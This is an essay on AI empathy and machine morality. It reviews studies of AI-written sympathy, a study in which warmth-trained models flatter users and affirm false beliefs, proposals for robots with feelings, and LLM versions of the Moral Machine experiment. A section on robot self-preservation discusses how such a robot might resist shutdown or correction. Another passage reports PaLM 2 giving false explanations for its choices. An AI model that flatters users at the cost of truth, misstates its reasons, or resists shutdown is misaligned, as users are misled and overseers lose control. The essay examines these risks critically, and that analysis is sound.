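Wenger and colleagues also labelled everything truthfully, and their AI was still rated above people. Their result may differ from that of Yin and colleagues because the model was newer, or because participants could choose their source. Yin and colleagues assigned people to a source, while a participant who has just picked the AI deck presumably doesn't mind much that an AI is writing. If that is right, the AI label will lower ratings most where people can't choose, as when a hospital routes every message through a chatbot.

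Some people in Rubin and colleagues' research were also willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply when they could have had one from an AI immediately, according to the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*.

### Whether empathy without feeling is worth having

The main opponents in this debate agree on most of these findings but disagree about what follows from them. Perry and Michael Inzlicht, who welcomes empathetic AI, co-wrote a review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), which accepts that people rate AI's language higher, rate it lower when they know it came from AI, and still prefer humans.

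Perry argued in 2023 that AI will never provide what matters in human empathy, for two reasons. First, comfort depends on the sense that someone else really shares your pain or joy, and knowing that a machine produced the words destroys that sense. Second, human empathy is limited and takes effort, so a person who gives it to you shows that you matter to them. A chatbot's reply doesn't show this, because it takes no effort and the chatbot would have said much the same to anyone.

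In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) reply that this makes the value of empathy depend too much on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. Attitudes also change. In one experiment they cite, people who were told that a chatbot had caring motives found it more empathetic than did those who were told otherwise.

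The parent example doesn't fully support the argument, because Perry could say that the value comes from the parent's caring, even if the child's opinion doesn't matter. The chatbot experiment can also be used to support either side. If a sentence about a program's motives can make it seem more caring, people's sense of being cared for is a poor guide to whether anything cares about them.

Tagesson and Stenseke also dispute the argument that empathy has to be scarce to be genuine. They describe research in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic, and more likely to hug a member of another group. Nobody who received such a hug would think it less genuine because the hugger believed empathy was unlimited. This is a good objection, but the hugger could still have chosen to walk past, and a chatbot has no such choice. Tagesson and Stenseke respond by describing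 a future program that devotes itself to one person and grows closer to them over time. Some people would surely feel special to such a program, but it is harder to say whether they would be, because the manufacturer would sell an equally devoted program to every other customer.

In a later version of the argument, *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry proposes that people use empathy to judge what to expect from a relationship. A friend who sits up with you after a funeral gives you evidence that she will come the next time too. Her messages are weaker evidence if she could have had a machine write them. This version explains why people object to AI editing even when a human sends the message, and it doesn't depend on what machines feel. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly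 predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt.

Wenger and colleagues' results on effort don't fully support either side. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, the opposite of what you would expect from Perry's argument. They may have been judging how much effort the text would have taken a person. But perceived effort went with a bigger rise in rated empathy when the reply came from a human. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort (on a five-point scale) went with 1.00 extra points of rated empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI ones. These are correlations, and people who liked a reply may have given it high marks for everything. Still, they fit the idea that people read a human's effort as a sign of something beyond the words.

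In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues make the case for AI empathy by asking whether its expressions help the people who receive them, leaving aside whether a machine can have empathy. Humans get tired of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group. In the researchers' informal trials, a 2023 version of ChatGPT showed none of these habits. People may also confide in a machine more readily because they don't fear its judgment.

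The alternative to a chatbot is often no reply at all. If the widow lies awake at three in the morning and the only nurse is busy with an emergency, a kind reply from a machine doesn't replace a better one from a person. None of the studies above tested this, because they compared AI with human writers, not with silence. They didn't compare it with a close friend either, and Cameron suspects that people would accept clumsier empathy from someone who knows them well.

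Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, thinks the word "AI" misleads people here. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he argues that a language model blends the ways countless people have comforted each other. Blending removes individual lapses, much as the average of many guesses at an animal's weight is closer than most of the single guesses. His account explains why the words are good and traces the comfort back to people, but those people were comforting someone else.

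The philosopher and cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero argues that empathy needs a living body, so better words wouldn't give a chatbot empathy. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so events can be good or bad for them, but a language model has nothing at stake in whether a conversation goes well. If he is right, a machine can describe the widow's loss without knowing what it is to lose something. That counts against affective empathy in chatbots more clearly than against cognitive empathy, since people often work out what others feel about troubles they have never had. It also doesn't answer Inzlicht and colleagues' question, because a reply from a machine with nothing at stake might still help the widow sleep.

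Inzlicht and colleagues concede several dangers. Hiding that the sympathy comes from a machine would be dishonest. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing, or leave their own condolences to a machine and lose the skill of offering them. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, propose using the technology to train people instead. There is some support for this, as volunteers on a mental health platform wrote more empathetic messages with an AI's suggestions than without them. The remaining dangers are that sympathy makes people easier to manipulate, and that a machine which sympathises with everything will endorse things it shouldn't.

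### What training for warmth does to accuracy

There is now stronger evidence for that last danger. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style. They trained five models on the results, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. The rewriting instructions, given in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to keep every fact unchanged while adding reassurance and validating the user's feelings.

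The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to the results for plain questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In the paper's illustration, someone who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

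Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of them on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest one. The warm training seems to have left their knowledge intact but made them less likely to state unwelcome facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from human writing, in which warm people often soften the truth.

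The finding comes from five models, all from 2024, that were trained for warmth without also being rewarded for accuracy. A careful developer could reward both. A kind doctor can tell a patient bad news, so there is no reason to think warmth and accuracy can't go together. The researchers also appear to have become more cautious. The preprint's title says that such training "makes" models less reliable, while the published title says that it "can" reduce accuracy.

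But the result does undermine the ratings. If the widow says she is worn out and thinks she can stop taking her heart tablets, a reply that agrees with her may well feel more empathetic than one that doesn't. A developer who selects models by how empathetic people find them could end up selecting for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Sycophancy also affects a model's moral judgment when a user tells it only one side of a quarrel.

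### What people tell an empathetic chatbot

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users in the summer of 2025. Most thought a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them, but they credited it with understanding, supportive words and practical help. Almost all said they disclosed more when they perceived empathy of this kind. One had talked at length to a chatbot about grieving for her father, and valued the way it remembered what she had said.

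Some people found it easier to talk to a chatbot because it lacked feelings. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because he wouldn't be embarrassed in front of a computer program. Inzlicht and colleagues count this openness as an advantage of AI, and it may be one for someone with a shameful secret, but a company then holds that secret. Warning users that the machine doesn't care would do little to protect them, since most of these users already believed that and confided in it anyway.

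Sympathy could also backfire. When a chatbot failed at a task and then expressed sympathy for the user's frustration, a few people felt that it was managing them and became less willing to open up.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because they covered only 21 people, all of whom had to have perceived empathy from a chatbot to take part. They also rely on what people remember sharing, with no comparison to a less empathetic chatbot. But some details are worrying. A few participants assumed that a chatbot designed to be empathetic would protect their data better, which doesn't follow. Most did nothing to protect their privacy in these conversations. A few stuck to typing because they thought they would reveal more if they spoke, but a patient whose care robot talks can't take that precaution.

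## The proposal to make machines moral by giving them feelings

Some neuroscientists agree that a machine with nothing at stake can't care about anyone, so they propose building machines that have something to lose. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as body temperature within survivable limits. On their account, feelings are how an animal's mind registers the state of its body. An animal short of food feels bad, which drives it to eat.

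A robot that people keep charged and repaired has no use for feelings that signal the state of its body. Man and Damasio wanted robots to look after their own bodies, which engineers could make partly from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and find a way to repair it. They expected this to make robots more adaptable, but added a requirement for empathy to make them moral. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they proposed two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and expected a robot to behave ethically because of "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others".

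Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that included Man and Damasio, turned this into an argument about safety. They object that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on recognising feelings and responding suitably, and leaves out feeling itself. A sociopath (used here much like "psychopath") can see that you are frightened and carry on, because your fear doesn't hurt them. A robot with only cognitive empathy would be in the same position. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a machine that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio says that such a machine must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself" (quoted by Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's own university).

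### From a low battery to someone else's sadness

Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno built an early working example, a robot called MEI, which they described in 2015. A newborn cries when it is hungry or cold, and Lim and Yalçin point out that for a robot, a low battery is a little like hunger and an overheated motor is a little like being too hot. MEI's battery and temperature readings put it into one of two states, "flourishing" or "distress".

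An artificial insula then gives these readings a value. The insula is a brain region that monitors the body's condition and is active both when people are in pain and when they empathise with someone else. Lim and Yalçin illustrate its role with a robot that blinks a red light when its battery is low. If an engineer wires the battery straight to the light, the light is just a warning lamp. The engineer can instead send the battery reading to a central hub, which also receives a signal when the robot gets stuck. The hub labels both events as bad and passes that label on, so the same light can signal either problem and the robot can also slow down to save power.

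MEI also had to learn what distress sounds like in people. Human caregivers spoke to it in the exaggerated approving or comforting tones that adults use with babies, and MEI matched its voice and movements to theirs. It built statistical models that linked what it heard to its own state at the time. If the robot often hears a comforting voice when its battery is low, it comes to associate that kind of voice with distress. The researchers then played it unfamiliar adult voices, and it associated happy ones with flourishing 90% of the time and sad ones with distress 84% of the time.

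The result is neat because MEI had trained only on baby talk, but it only concerns recognition. A sad voice didn't drain MEI's battery, and the test didn't measure whether MEI would do anything for the sad person. Lim and Yalçin call this a basic version and think fuller emotional development would take far more learning.

They care about the learning because they think authenticity depends partly on how something came about, much as a theme-park castle is more convincing if skilled craftsmen built it by 18th-century methods. This idea is hard to apply to software, because an engineer could copy everything MEI had learned onto a second robot that nobody had ever comforted, and the two would behave identically.

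In their 2022 specification of an empathetic, ethical AI, Michael Timothy Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama suggested a more abstract way to link self and other. They divide a symbol into a sign, such as the word "grasp", the thing it refers to, and an "interpretant", which connects the two and determines how the symbol affects whoever perceives it. Some brain cells respond both when an animal grasps something and when it watches another do so. Bennett and Maruyama propose that a machine could likewise use the same interpretant for its own experience and for what it observes in others. If "I am damaged" is bad for the machine, then "she is damaged" would be bad for it in the same way. The machine would also need to tell its own experience from other people's, or it would look for a fault in its own leg when a patient fell.

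Both designs depend on some similarity between the machine and the person. A robot can perhaps understand a patient's fever by comparing it to its own overheating, but nothing that happens to its battery is much like the grief of the widow who refuses her lunch. MEI partly avoids the problem by learning from voices, but it then has only the category "distress", which doesn't distinguish grief from hunger.

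### Seeing that a partner is hungry, and minding

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested in simulation whether linking one agent's needs to another's makes the first agent help the second. They based their simplest environment on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step unless the agent gets food.

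An agent's drive measures how far its body is from its ideal state. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when energy is low, and the agent receives a reward whenever its drive falls. If the agent with the food is full and its partner is hungry, eating keeps the agent full, while passing the food carries a 10% chance of raising its own drive by 2.94, an expected rise of 0.29. Sharing never benefits the agent, even if it can see that its partner is hungry.

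Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Feeding the hungry partner now lowers the agent's total drive by 1.47, for the same expected cost of 0.29, so sharing pays.

The trained agents behaved as this arithmetic predicts. In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions and infer its partner's energy from an "expression". It learned how its own energy levels showed in its expression, then applied the same rule to the partner. When the agent could only observe its partner, the pair lasted about 350 steps on average. When the partner's estimated need counted as the agent's own, they lasted about 2,150. With both kinds of empathy they lasted 2,600 to 2,800, probably because an agent that could see its partner's state didn't have to hand out food indiscriminately.

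This supports the claim that understanding someone's needs isn't enough to make an agent help. But the researchers had given the observing agent no reason to help, so it's no surprise that it didn't. The simulated agents needed a motive, and the formula doesn't require that motive to be a feeling. An engineer who wrote "the patient's hunger is bad" into a robot's goals would be adding the same term, and nobody would call that affective empathy.

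Somebody also has to choose the weight of 0.5 given to the partner's need. If both agents are hungry, eating lowers the first agent's drive by 2.94 and feeding the partner lowers it by only 1.47, so the agent eats first. A care robot with that setting might recharge itself before answering a patient's call. Engineers have to decide how much a patient's need should count against the robot's, which is a moral question, before the robot feels anything. Crable describes a version in which undesired actions would upset a machine's internal balance and good ones would restore it, but people would still have to decide first which actions are good.

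In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to do without a built-in link. They argue that a mortal agent should try to keep as many future options open as it can, a goal they call empowerment. Other agents can widen those options by sharing information or pulling it out of a ditch, so over a long enough period the agent benefits from keeping them capable. It may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

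One of Yoshida and Man's environments looks like a good test of this. Two agents roamed a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep the other alive, but without the built-in link they still didn't learn to help. The result isn't decisive, because each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps and training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a favour returned that far ahead counted for almost nothing. Agents that gave future rewards more weight might learn to help, but people would still have to worry about how such an agent would treat someone who can't help it in return, such as many hospital patients.

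### Sympathy and the evidence from psychopathy

The idea that morality grows out of shared feeling is much older than robots. David Hume argued in the 18th century that we approve and disapprove of conduct because other people's pleasures and pains pass to us through sympathy. On his view, you can work out by reason that a push will break someone's arm, but reason alone can't make you care. Adam Smith thought that we sympathise by imagining ourselves in another person's situation, and that we approve of their reaction if we can share it. If either is right, a machine that shares no feelings lacks the basis for moral judgment.

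Psychopathy looks like a natural test, since it involves reduced empathy in people who can reason well. *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) reviews research by the psychologist James Blair and others on whether psychopaths distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a child, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Children as young as three can usually do this. They accept that talking is fine if the teacher allows it, but think hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. The psychopaths in Blair's research failed to make the distinction, and some said that hitting a child was wrong because it wasn't "socially acceptable".

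Nerantzi concludes from this finding that psychopaths treat every wrong as a matter of convention. But *Psychopaths and blame* notes that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. Offenders who wanted to seem reformed might well answer that way. The failure may still come from a lack of empathy, but it isn't good evidence that psychopaths think hitting, like talking, is wrong only by convention.

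Later studies suggest a narrower problem. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found that psychopathy impaired people's judgments about frightening others but hardly affected their judgments about physically hurting them. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) states its result in its title. So shared feeling may matter more for acting on a moral judgment than for making one. That fits the aim of Damasio and his colleagues, who mainly want to restrain harmful behaviour. It also means that a machine without empathy might give verdicts most people accept.

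Psychopathy is linked to weaker understanding of other people's feelings as well as weaker sharing of them, so the usual picture of the psychopath who reads people perfectly and feels nothing is also too simple. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with the affective deficit slightly larger. Another meta-analysis, *Cold hearts and dark minds*, put the correlation between psychopathy and affective empathy at about −0.35. The square of that is 0.12, so differences in affective empathy account for only about an eighth of the variation in psychopathy. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, highly psychopathic prisoners scored lower on both perspective-taking and concern for others,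 but only the gap in concern remained once the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two.

A more basic difficulty with using psychopaths to argue for vulnerable robots is that psychopaths are already vulnerable. They have bodies, get hurt and die, and this doesn't make them kind. Their problem seems to lie in the link between other people's pain and their own. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners and found that imagining someone else in pain didn't evoke empathy in those with high psychopathy scores. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes another team's study, in which people watched clips of a hand being hurt. Participants with psychopathy responded unusually when they just watched, but much like everyone else when told to imagine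 what the person felt. The results conflict on whether such instructions help, but neither study gives a reason to think that a more fragile body would.

### Whether empathy is a good guide

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz think that empathy is a poor basis for morality, even in people who have plenty of it. Bloom compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. We tend to empathise more with people who are close by, who resemble us, or whose names and faces we know. Prinz adds that we seem to make many moral judgments without empathy. We can think tax fraud is wrong without picturing a victim, and we can object to being robbed without empathising with anyone.

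Daniel Batson and colleagues tested empathy's effect on fairness in 1995. They played students an interview with Sheri Summers, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list for treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All the students could then move her up the list, ahead of children with stronger claims. Of those who had imagined her feelings, 73% did so, compared with 33% of those who had listened objectively.

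The students were kind to Sheri, but their kindness harmed the other children, whose interviews nobody had heard. A care robot would face this choice every day. If it responds to whatever distress it detects, it will spend its time with the patient who calls out and neglect one who never complains but may be sicker.

Hume and Smith knew about this problem. Smith imagined a man who would lie awake at the prospect of losing his little finger but sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Smith's solution was to judge as an impartial spectator would, and Hume thought that we correct our sympathies by taking a point of view that others can share. Their defenders can therefore reply that Batson's students needed more empathy, because if they had imagined the other children too, some of them might have left Sheri where she was.

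This reply is somewhat persuasive for people, but we can't imagine the feelings of everyone on a long list, and we need something other than empathy to work out whom we have left out. Bloom's alternative to empathy is compassion guided by reasoning, so the two sides may disagree less than their slogans suggest. The psychopathy evidence doesn't contradict him either, because the prisoners lacked concern for others, which Bloom wants to keep.

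A machine might broaden its empathy more easily than a person can. Engineers could extend Yoshida and Man's formula to thirty patients and weight them equally, and the robot wouldn't favour relatives or get tired. It would still underestimate the distress of people who hide it, and of people whose expressions differ from the ones in its training data. Equal weights can also be unfair, because two patients with mild complaints could together outweigh one in serious pain. The robot's moral judgment then depends on how it measures and adds up distress, and its designers need to defend those rules whether or not it feels anything.

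### Suffering and self-protection

Lim and Yalçin ask whether anyone should build a robot that really feels sorry. It would have to be able to feel distress, so creating it could amount to inflicting pain. A robot that felt the distress of everyone on a ward would be miserable at work, and its manufacturer could make thousands of copies.

Defenders of the proposal could answer that the robot's distress need only be a number, as it is in the simulations. That would spare the robot pain but give up much of the argument, because Christov-Moore and colleagues object to machines that handle other people's feelings without having any, and a robot whose "distress" is only a number is arguably one of them. The proposal works as described only if the robot feels something, in which case its pain is a reason against building it.

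Lim and Yalçin also worry that a robot driven to reduce its own pain would have something like a survival instinct, and might try to eliminate the sources of its pain. These could include the people who come to it for empathy. In Yoshida and Man's first simulation, the agent could relieve its partner's distress only by feeding it. A robot on a ward would have more options. If the widow's crying hurt the robot, it could comfort her, but it could also stay out of her room, as the overwhelmed nurse does, or press the doctor to sedate her.

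The proposed survival instinct also weakens the comparison with sociopaths. They are dangerous partly because they want things for themselves and don't mind who gets hurt. People set the goals of today's care robots, and a machine may pursue such goals ruthlessly, but it needn't put itself first. The proposal would give it self-interest and then rely on empathy to restrain it.

Man and Damasio consider this danger and suggest that a feeling robot wouldn't threaten people as long as it also had empathy. People's safety would then depend on that empathy working. Fisher is also fairly optimistic, arguing in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that self-preservation needn't endanger people if engineers design it properly.

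Christov-Moore and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They think that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. They also expect a mortal agent to become wary of anything it can't undo, and therefore cautious about drastic acts. But they define the most irreversible event for an agent as one after which it can no longer act, even if somebody else could repair it later, and being switched off seems to fit that definition. Unless its designers made an exception, such a robot might resist a nurse who tries to switch it off because it is upsetting a patient.

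## The Moral Machine: what people want a driverless car to do

Engineers who have to decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's can ask the public instead of relying on their own judgment. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues did this for driverless cars in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors to their website, the Moral Machine, played a game about unavoidable crashes and made about 40 million decisions, from 233 countries and territories.

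In each dilemma, a driverless car's brakes fail, and somebody will die whether it stays on course or swerves. The player sees a picture of each outcome and clicks on the one they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving into a barrier kills the passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

The game varied nine factors. Six described the possible victims: humans or pets, more people or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The other three were whether the car would have to swerve to save them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six factors about the victims and one that the program generated entirely at random.

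### How to estimate the effect of one factor

The researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of an option affects people's choices. They would have learned little from comparing answers to a single dilemma, because the program could produce about 26 million dilemmas and hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

Take 1,000 dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one, and suppose players spare the younger group in 745 of them and the older group in 255. The effect of age is the difference between the two rates:

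0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

Awad and colleagues found this effect of age. An effect of 0 would mean that players spared the young and the old equally often, and an effect of 1 would mean that they always spared the young.

The difference reflects age because the program chose the other features at random. For example, the younger group was in the car's path about as often as the older one, so a dislike of swerving would cancel out. Some features couldn't vary freely: only pedestrians could jaywalk, not passengers. The researchers therefore compared passengers with pedestrians using only dilemmas without crossing signals. Otherwise, players' disapproval of jaywalkers would have looked like indifference to pedestrians.

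An effect of 0.49 is an average over many players, so it doesn't show how any one of them decided. It could arise if every player spared the young about three-quarters of the time, or if about three-quarters of players always spared the young and the rest always spared the old.

### What players preferred, and where

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Players also favoured, though less strongly, people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people and women. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

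Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. Players were most inclined to spare a baby in a pushchair, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Although players generally preferred to spare humans over animals, they were less inclined to spare a criminal than a dog.

Nearly half a million players answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. These traits made little difference to their choices, and none divided players into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, women favoured female characters more than men did, but men favoured them too.

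Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 players and grouped those with similar preferences, which produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

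The preferences for sparing young people and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Southern players also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters gave about the same weight to whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

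Some of these differences are correlated with features of the countries. Players in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group (a correlation of 0.5), and players in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for saving people of high status (0.41). The researchers mention that living with inequality may teach people to value the rich more, but they also suggest that a general belief in equality could affect both how much inequality a country tolerates and how its people play the game.

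The players were volunteers, mostly men, and mostly in their twenties and thirties with some university education. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, the results barely changed, apart from the small preference for sparing pedestrians. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for any other differences between people who choose to play such a game and people who don't.

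The findings partly conflict with the only official rules that existed at the time. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled that driverless cars must put human life above animal life, as nearly all players would want. But it also prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age, and the preference for sparing the young was one of the strongest in the experiment. Awad and colleagues think a government that gives children no priority should prepare for public anger when a car kills a child it could have spared, though they don't say governments must follow public opinion.

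### What forced choices leave out

The most common complaint about the Moral Machine is that its dilemmas hardly ever happen, since a car that has time to count the pedestrians and judge their ages probably has time to slow down. The designers reply that nobody knows how often such dilemmas arise, because drivers who die in crashes can't report them and drivers who survive may not have noticed them. They add that we need to agree on the rules in advance, however rare the cases are.

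Their better reply is that cars constantly make milder decisions of the same kind. A car passing between a cyclist and a lorry can give the cyclist more room by moving closer to the lorry, which puts its own passengers at slightly more risk. Every such adjustment moves some risk from one person to another, and across millions of journeys somebody will die because of how engineers set these adjustments.

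This makes the experiment less useful, even though it makes the subject more important. In the game, the car identifies everyone correctly and predicts with certainty who will die. The designers concede that this is technologically unrealistic, and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. But a player who would kill one pensioner to save one child hasn't said how much extra danger a pensioner should face to make a child slightly safer. Many people who would make that choice might reject a car that routinely drove closer to old people.

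The game also had no option for treating people equally. A player who thought a car should ignore social status still had to choose between killing the executive and killing the homeless man. The designers point out that players could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. Because the game randomly chose who was in the way, a player who did this would have added nothing to the measured effect of status.

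That is correct, but it requires players to think about a policy while the screen shows them victims to compare. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option to treat the two sides equally, and most chose it for features such as age, sex and status. The two results are compatible, because you can believe that a car should ignore age and still save the child if someone makes you choose. The Moral Machine measures the second preference, which is less relevant for a car that could be designed not to estimate anyone's age.

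Players also didn't have to give reasons or answer objections, so their clicks are closer to moral intuitions than to considered judgments. And the players knew almost nothing about the victims. For example, the designers left out whether the player was related to anyone in the crash, because their earlier research had found no strong effect from this.

### Language models in the same dilemmas

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) wrote the dilemmas out as text and gave them to four models, all since replaced. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 each received 50,000 dilemmas. GPT-4 received 10,000 because it was more expensive. Takemoto asked the models which case was "better for autonomous driving" and estimated the effect of each factor in the same way as for the human players.

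To compare a model with people, Takemoto treated the nine effects as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between the two:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ is the model's effect for the first factor and h₁ is people's effect for the same factor. If a model differs from people by 0.3 on each of two factors and matches them on the other seven, the distance is √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42.

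GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people, and PaLM 2 was furthest from them. PaLM 2 even slightly favored killing the larger group. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often answered, falsely, that fewer people would die. It gave the same reason for saving unfit people over athletes when the two groups were the same size. PaLM 2 gave a reason that most people accept for choices that didn't fit it, which looks more like a failure to follow the scenario than an unusual moral outlook.

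Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models, the newest from 2024. The choices of commercial models were relatively close to people's, as were those of openly available models with more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer. Newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. Between versions 3 and 3.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet moved towards human preferences, while its smaller Claude Haiku moved away from them.

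The table gives approximate effects for people and two OpenAI model families. Some human figures are ranges because bin Ahmad and Takemoto report slightly different values in different places.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 to 0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
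| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The models' choices mostly showed the same preferences as people's, but more strongly. Age was an exception, with an effect of only 0.2 for most GPT-4o models, compared with 0.5 for people. A few models reversed human preferences. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured passengers over pedestrians and people of low status over people of high status.

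The distance measure doesn't show whether a model exaggerates people's preferences or reverses them. People's effect for pedestrians is 0.1, so models at 0.5 and −0.3 are equally far from it, although the first shares most people's preference and the second has the opposite one. A low distance is good evidence that a model's preferences are similar to people's, but a high one is harder to interpret.

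Takemoto suggests that language models make more uncompromising decisions than humans, perhaps because training rewards confident predictions. This may be unfair to the models, because it compares one model with a crowd. Suppose that 80 people in 100 would always save the human and 20 would always save the pet. Each person is completely uncompromising, but their combined effect is only 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2). A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 1. GPT-4's high scores therefore show that it matches the distribution of human answers poorly, but they are also what we would expect if it almost always matched the majority's verdict.

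People probably want a driverless car, like a care robot, to match their verdicts. Exaggeration is more worrying where people are almost evenly divided. If the effect is 0.1, people spare pedestrians 55% of the time and passengers 45%. A model with an effect of 0.5 spares pedestrians 75% of the time, which turns a slight preference into a strong one.

These experiments also have a technical problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran Takemoto's program and found that it did not balance the order of the options. The outcome that saved the larger group appeared as "Case 1" 6,256 times and as "Case 2" only 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have saved the larger group 75% of the time and appeared to have a moral preference with an effect of 0.5. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto say they followed the earlier method, so some of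 their results may have the same fault.

With balanced dilemmas, several small models had hardly any preferences on many of the factors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 still had fairly consistent preferences, but many of these preferences differed from those Takemoto had reported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Trivial changes in wording also altered the answers. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the small Llama 2's answers and 20% of the large Llama 3.1's. The large model gave the same answer to all 16 wordings of a dilemma only 12.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg conclude that such models aren't capable of moral reasoning about these dilemmas.

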